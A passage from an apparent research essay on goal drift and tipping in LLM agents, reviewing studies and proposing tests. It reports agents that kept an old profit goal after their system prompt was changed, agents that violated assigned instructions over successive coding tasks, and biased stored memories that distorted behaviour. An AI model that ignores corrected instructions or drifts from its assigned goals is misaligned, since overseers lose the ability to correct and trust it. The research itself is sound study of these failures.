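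This takeover is close to a test of basins of attraction, because the instructions and the kind of pressure stay the same and only the starting context differs. Qwen3-235B keeps the assigned goal when it starts from a clean context but moves away from it when it starts from a drifted one. We would expect this if the model had a second stable behaviour with its own basin. But ten steps are too few to show that the second behaviour lasts, all the runs continued the same simulation, and results varied a lot between runs. Most models also recovered from a similar takeover in a task where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, so any second basin depends on the task.

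Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the agent's goal from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Nearly every run followed only one of the two goals.

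This is the best candidate for rate-induced tipping among these experiments, because which of two distinct behaviours the agent follows seems to depend on its history. To test it, researchers would have to confirm that the agents that failed to switch pursue low emissions when they start with that goal, then change the prompt in many small stages and see whether those agents follow the change. Menon and colleagues made the change in only one step.

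In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row. The instructions favoured one value, and comments in the code supported another. In one setting, GPT-5 mini was told to favour efficiency over repeated security checks. It violated this instruction more often as the tasks went on, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely violated it. Agents were generally more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy, so "drift" here often meant a move towards more cautious code.

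None of these studies reports applying the same pressure at different speeds. They vary the models, the prompts, the presence of pressure, the starting context and the length of the run. Comparing runs of different lengths doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a longer run gives the agent more material to imitate as well as more time to adapt. A direct test could order 30 pressure messages from mild to severe and spread them over 30, 60 or 120 steps, with neutral steps beforehand to keep the total length equal. All the runs should then continue for a while after the last message. If only the agents under rapidly rising pressure lost the goal, speed would be the likely cause.

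### Stored memory and changing weights

Some agents also save notes in one conversation and load them in later ones. The moving stable state would then be the set of notes the agent would end up with if its tasks and users stayed the same. A threshold could arise if misleading notes lead to actions that produce more misleading notes. Above a certain share of misleading notes, the agent would add new ones faster than it corrects them.

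There is good evidence that stored notes affect behaviour. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories worsened the agents' choice of tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The experiment varied the content of the memories but did not test how quickly they changed.

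*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the distance between an agent's current memory and a trusted record. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a way to compare paired runs, one with a particular memory neutralized, to see how that memory changes the next action and the outcome. These methods could detect a displacement or trace its cause. To find a threshold, researchers would also have to let the agent continue from memories with different amounts of bias and see which ones it recovers from.

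If an agent updates its weights during use, everything that holds for learning algorithms with changing losses also holds for it, including the dependence on the learning rate. The agent's actions would also influence the data it learns from, which could create additional stable states. Comparing gradual and abrupt fine-tuning would be a sensible first test.

### Slow drift is a different failure

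A more common worry is that small changes add up. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* that as an agent's memory grows, the agent repeatedly encounters situations its training didn't cover, and corrections become less effective.

Whether errors accumulate depends mainly on the corrections. Suppose that the agent's memory adds an error $e$ between one correction and the next. If every correction removes half of the total error, the error left after each correction levels off at $e$. If every correction removes a tenth, it levels off at $9e$. But if the $n$th correction removes only a share $1/n$, the error after $n$ corrections is

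$$\frac{(n-1)\,e}{2} ,$$

which grows without limit. Halving the error between corrections and making twice as many of them leaves the total almost unchanged. Slower change therefore doesn't solve the problem in this example.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes alignment drift in similar terms, as a gradual change over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations by Lam and colleagues that model drift as random diffusion and find substantial changes in behaviour after about 1,000 interactions, though it treats that number only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. In a simple random walk with one step of size $s$ per interaction, the typical distance after $n$ interactions is $s\sqrt n$, however long they take.

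Dongre and colleagues found that drift levelled off and that reminders reduced it, which is a reason to doubt that drift must grow forever. But they studied conversations of around ten turns, and they distinguish the loss of information in a context from a change in values. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that the slow effects of long-term use remain poorly understood. These effects may also be hard to notice, because a system can seem more useful and familiar to its user as it drifts.

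Drift of this kind needs no threshold and has no critical rate. A run at a tenth of the speed would drift to the same point later, whereas a system subject to rate-induced tipping would keep its original behaviour at the slower speed. Drift can still contribute to tipping, because an agent that has slowly drifted towards a threshold could tip under a rapid change that would not have tipped it earlier.

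### Tipping within a single answer

Even a model without memory has a state while it writes an answer, because each new word depends on the words before it. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, derive a formula for when an answer turns from good to bad. They represent the prompt, good output and bad output by vectors $A$, $B$ and $D$, and assume that the model picks whichever output aligns better with a weighted average of the text so far. If the prompt favours good output, but good output itself aligns better with $D$ than with $B$, each good item moves the average closer to the switch. For a single prompt, the number of good items before the first bad one is

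$$n^* = \frac{A\cdot B - A\cdot D}{B\cdot D - B\cdot B}\; e^{(A\cdot B - B\cdot B)/T} ,$$

rounded up, where $T$ is a scaling constant.

Johnson and Huo tested this on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Excluding two borderline cases, they found that the formula correctly predicted whether the switch was immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases. However, most switches were immediate. In a slightly different count of 18 cases, the formula was right in 16, while always guessing "immediate" was right in 13. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the theory to many layers and reports 19 correct classifications out of 21, with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

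The formula depends on the number of items and has no rate term, so this isn't rate-induced tipping. If you treat the accumulated text as an input, the switch happens at a critical level, as in bifurcation-induced tipping. If you treat it as part of the state instead, the good output was never stable, because producing it leads to the switch. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) describes another failure that depends on level. In three test environments, agents became unreliable when the amount or interdependence of the information they had to track passed a critical point. That point differed between models.
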